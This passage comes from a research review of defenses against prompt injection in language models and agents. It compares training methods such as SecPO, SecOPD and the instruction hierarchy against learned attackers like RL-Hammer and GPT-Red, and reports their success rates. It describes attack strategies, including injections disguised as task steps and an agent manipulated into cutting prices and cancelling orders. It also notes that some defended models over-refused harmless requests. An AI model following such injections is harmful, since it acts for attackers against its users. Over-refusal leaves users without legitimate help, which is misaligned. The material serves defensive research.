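The results support both explanations. Stronger training attacks reduced the ASR everywhere, and the new loss reduced it further in every comparison. The loss made the larger difference for Qwen under the genetic search, perhaps because the borrowed injections suited that model less well. This comparison does not show what the loss would achieve with fixed injections. Average utility on six benchmarks hardly changed.

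The improvement carried over to agents, although the training data contained no agent examples. On 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each, the genetic search succeeded in 65 cases (an ASR of 81.3%) against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 63 (78.8%) against the version trained by Meta SecAlign's method and 7 (8.8%) against the SecPO version. Against such a persistent attacker, Meta SecAlign's method reduced the number of successful attacks by only two, even though it had reduced the static ASR on AgentDojo from 26.9% to 2.2%. The injections that still beat SecPO often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

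### Two other attempts to repair it

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) blame a different feature of DPO, its scoring of each response as a whole. A model under attack often answers the user properly and then adds what the attacker wanted, and a single score cannot separate the good part from the bad.

SecOPD scores every token. The model in training responds to the injected input, and the undefended model, which sees only the clean input, rates each token *z*ₜ of that response:

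*A*ₜ = log π_ref(*z*ₜ | *x*₀, earlier tokens) − log π_θ(*z*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens).

If both models give a token a probability of 0.6, its score is 0 and training doesn't push its probability up or down. If the token belongs to a sentence that only the injection explains, the model in training might give it a probability of 0.9 and the undefended model 0.001. Its score is then about −6.8, and training makes the token less likely.

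On SEP, with ten attempts per case, PISmith's ASR against Qwen3.6-27B was 9.0% after SecOPD training and 94.0% after training with Meta SecAlign's method. SecOPD trains on simple, fixed injections, which suggests that strong training attacks are not always necessary. But SecOPD was still vulnerable to a different attack with many more attempts. In the SecPO paper's tests, the genetic search, with 800 attempts per case, reached 86.7% against a SecOPD model. Training on SecPO's optimized injections instead of the fixed ones lowered this to 34.4%.

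*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) has the model learn from its own mistakes. The method inserts injections into records of agents at work and samples what the model would do next. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the sampled actions that carried out the injected instructions, and the original model trains on the explanation and the correct action.

This is the only one of the three newer defenses whose developers tested it against RL-Hammer itself. SecPO was tested against PISmith, the genetic search and another search attack called TAP, and SecOPD was tested against PISmith and, later, the genetic search. PISmith is a reasonable substitute, since it did at least as well as RL-Hammer in Yin and colleagues' comparison. However, the PISmith attackers in these tests were trained on only 100 question-answering examples and were not adapted further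 to SEP, so the tests may understate what such an attacker could do.

To test Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning against RL-Hammer, its developers trained new attackers against each model and used 100 InjecAgent cases, with one attempt per case. Averaged over two training runs, the final ASR was 98.5% against undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 69.5% against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 17.5% against the model trained with Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, after peaking at 26.5%. Having the model analyze its own bad actions seems to have been essential. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the final ASR was 17.0% with the full method but 65.0% when the explanations only identified the injection.

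These attackers trained for only half as long as Wen and colleagues' attackers, which probably explains why Meta-SecAlign-8B resisted attack better here than in the original test, where the ASR was 98%. The ASR against Meta-SecAlign-8B was at its highest when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have raised it. The ASR against the new model had stopped rising well before the end, which makes the 17.5% figure more credible, though a different attack might still succeed more often.

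## The second case: models trained with an instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy ranks several sources of instructions so that a model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict, whereas Meta SecAlign separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), and Wen and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models as examples of this defense.

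### How the hierarchy works

Wallace and colleagues compare language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They rank instructions by authority, with system messages first, user messages second, and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, such as a user telling the chatbot to sell a car for $1, and refuse only when it has no other way to proceed.

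To make aligned training examples, a language model writes a request with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into pieces that go into messages of different rank. The model being trained learns to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned examples, it learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. SecPO later used a similar idea in its loss.

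Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and other tool outputs as misaligned. They generated injections for this part of the training with an attacker model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to mislead an ordinary model. The defense therefore already used RL-Hammer's central idea. But the 2024 attacker was trained against a model without the hierarchy, so the defended model did not train on attacks optimized against itself.

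Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, later wrote the ranking as a formal rule. By then OpenAI had added a developer message between the system and user messages. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if this intersection is not empty, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

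Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it answers in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can follow both instructions, so the model disregards the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule doesn't stop every prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and a line in the page tells the agent to make a payment as well. The two instructions don't conflict. The agent can follow both, so under the rule it should pay. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by rejecting all instructions in tool outputs, but a model trained mostly on conflicting instructions may still be vulnerable to injections that only add a step.

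Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the hierarchy and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. They reported that robustness rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of training, such as injections in tools other than a browser. General capabilities were comparable, though the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. The test attacks were all static. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks and planned more explicit adversarial training.

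### Which of the tested models had it

RL-Hammer did not target GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did target GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's GPT-Red paper describes GPT-5.1, released shortly after RL-Hammer, as trained to follow the hierarchy. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same way. The evidence for GPT-5-mini is indirect. Guo and colleagues found that, before they trained it further, it put the system message first in 84% of conflicts with the user. All of these models plausibly had some hierarchy training, but the papers do not give the amount or the form.

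### RL-Hammer's results

Wen and colleagues tested the commercial models on their 100 InjecAgent cases with one attempt per case. The attacker for GPT-5 also trained on GPT-5-mini. The intervals in the table reflect the sampling error of a 100-case test.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent's default injections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
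| InjecAgent's enhanced injections | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer trained on this model | 98% | 92% | 72% | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| 95% interval for the row above | 93–99% | 85–96% | 63–80% | 85–96% | 74–89% | 68–84% |
| Best RL-Hammer attacker trained only on other models | 63% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 36% | 38% |

The text of the RL-Hammer paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% or more on every target, but the paper's table lists lower rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. No other attacker did better against either model. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, because a model that follows 72% of injections is not robust either.

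Sampling error matters more for comparisons between models. GPT-5 was clearly harder to attack than GPT-4o, but the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance. The intervals are probably too narrow, because many test cases share an attacker's goal and so are not independent, and because another training run might have produced a better or worse pattern.

AgentDojo was harder for the attacker. With one attempt per case, RL-Hammer reached an ASR of 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the best fixed injection. The ceilings for these two agents were 63% and 40%, so RL-Hammer reached about four-fifths of the ceiling on GPT-4o and two-thirds on Claude.

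Wallace and colleagues had reported that the hierarchy improved resistance to jailbreaks, and Wen and colleagues also used their method for these attacks. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on 99% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judged these successes, so they are weaker evidence than the injection results, which a program checked. Detectors, separate programs meant to flag injections, were also unreliable against RL-Hammer.

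### How much the hierarchy contributed

Wen and colleagues could compare Meta SecAlign with the Llama model it came from. They had no version of GPT-4o or GPT-5 without the instruction hierarchy. Their results therefore show that the deployed models were vulnerable, but not how much the hierarchy protected them. Without it, the trained attacker might have succeeded just as often, or it might have needed far less training.

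Google and Anthropic used their own training methods, yet their models resisted fixed injections about as well as OpenAI's did and failed at similar rates against trained attackers. The low static ASR of OpenAI's models and their high ASR under RL-Hammer are therefore both weak evidence about whether the hierarchy made a difference. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o does not settle the question either, because GPT-5 is newer, more capable and different in many other ways.

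### The cost of queries

An obvious objection is that a real attacker could not have obtained these results unnoticed. Training requires a great many queries to the target model, and Wen and colleagues concede that a provider might detect the queries and ban the attacker.

The attacker could try to avoid this by training on one model and attacking another. But an attacker trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases on that model and in none on GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 to the training raised the success rate on GPT-5 to 72% but lowered it to 29% on GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini was not simply an easier version of GPT-5.

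The objection does not apply to open-weight models such as Meta SecAlign, which an attacker can run privately. It is also weaker for some other commercial models. An attacker trained only on Meta-SecAlign-8B and undefended Llama reached 41% on GPT-4o-mini and 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without querying either one during training. An attacker that has settled on one pattern can also keep using it without further training until the provider changes the model.

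Catching suspicious accounts is a separate defense that may make an attack less likely but does not make the model itself more robust.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's next published work on the hierarchy was IH-Challenge, a training dataset released in March 2026. Chuan Guo, last author on the RL-Hammer paper, led the work after moving to OpenAI, and Milad Nasr, first author on *The Attacker Moves Second*, was a co-author. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-mini further on the dataset and compared the model before and after this training.

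In each task, a higher-ranked message sets a simple constraint, such as never revealing a PIN or answering only in a certain format, and a short program checks whether the response obeys it. The constraints are easy to follow, so a failure usually means the model gave priority to the wrong message. Another language model, stripped of its safety training, writes a lower-ranked message meant to cause a violation. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-mini, is told whether it worked, and revises it a limited number of times. GPT-5-mini then trains on the final message by reinforcement learning. The attacking model's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because they must work on an improving model.

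A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing everything, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | After IH-Challenge training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, OpenAI's internal injection test (one fixed attack per case) | 56% | 0% |
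| ASR, CyberSecEval 2 (one fixed attack per case) | 12% | 9% |
| ASR, human attackers (33 attempts per task before, 52 after, on average) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of chat comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, so the loss in utility was mainly in ordinary conversation. The human attackers were 127 paid workers who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of system and task type that they broke. They made more attempts against the newly trained model and still succeeded less often. This is good evidence of an improvement, though the tasks came from IH-Challenge and involved conflicts between chat messages rather than injections in tool outputs. The attackers also found failures in a model that had a perfect score on the internal injection test.

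Guo and colleagues then followed RL-Hammer's example and trained an attacker against the finished model. The attack success rate started low and climbed throughout the attacker's training. It climbed more slowly when a second copy of the model checked each response for violations. Guo and colleagues did not train an attacker against the original GPT-5-mini, so the experiment does not show how much IH-Challenge helped against learned attacks.

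### GPT-Red

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, does this on a very large scale. Eric Wallace, who proposed the hierarchy, is a lead author on the GPT-Red paper, and Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo are co-authors.

The attacker began as GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In each round, the attacker received a goal and a place to put its text, such as a search result or an email that the target would read. It could test drafts on the target and revise them before submitting one. The attacker earned a reward if the final attack worked and stayed within the threat model, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its own task.

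OpenAI compared self-play with simpler methods by training a smaller GPT-5 model on attacks from three sources: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust. This is more direct evidence for self-play than results from finished products, because successive products differ in much more than their training attacks.

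GPT-Red broke nearly every earlier model it attacked. In scenarios adapted from a public contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement. Part of the difference probably comes from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without it. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item for sale at that price and cancel another customer's order. Practicing on a simulation would also let an attacker avoid alerting the live agent's operator, which weakens the objection about queries.

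OpenAI then also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three versions, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had already used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

One type of attack imitates the target model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. When these attacks were placed directly in a chat message, their success rate, averaged over attempts, fell from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 to 4.1% on GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in less than 4% of attempts.

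The results were worse on attacks unlike those in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld some datasets and all of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. GPT-Red had also trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI said in its announcement that ordinary capabilities were unaffected, but gave no figures.

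### Figures from later system cards

OpenAI's later tests distinguish direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which come in tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 3, 2026 update. The average ASR per attempt for direct attacks on Sol was about 0.05%. For indirect attacks, it was 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna.

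The success rate against Luna depends heavily on the attacker. With ten attempts per case, the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages succeeded against Luna in 87.5% of cases. At OpenAI's average success rate of 2.94%, ten independent attempts would produce a success in at most about 26% of cases. The two tests used different tasks, but an attacker trained specifically on Luna evidently found weaknesses that OpenAI's average does not reflect.

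Older static tests no longer tell recent models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated ChatGPT models, reports that Sol resisted every known injection in a test of connectors, the links to outside services such as email. OpenAI dropped this test from its next major card because recent models had scored at or near the maximum.

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers a model released in September. OpenAI continued to train against its automated attackers, and the average ASR for indirect attacks fell from Sol's 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt. For direct attacks, it fell to 0.01%.

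The security company Gray Swan tested the same model on 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests earlier in the year. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an ASR of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is higher than OpenAI's own test would suggest. With independent attempts, an average of 0.21% per attempt can produce at least one success in no more than

1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

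of scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore harder for Astra than OpenAI's, perhaps because Astra had trained on attacks from OpenAI's own attackers. They were also older than the model and not adapted to it, so an attacker that trained on Astra could well do better.
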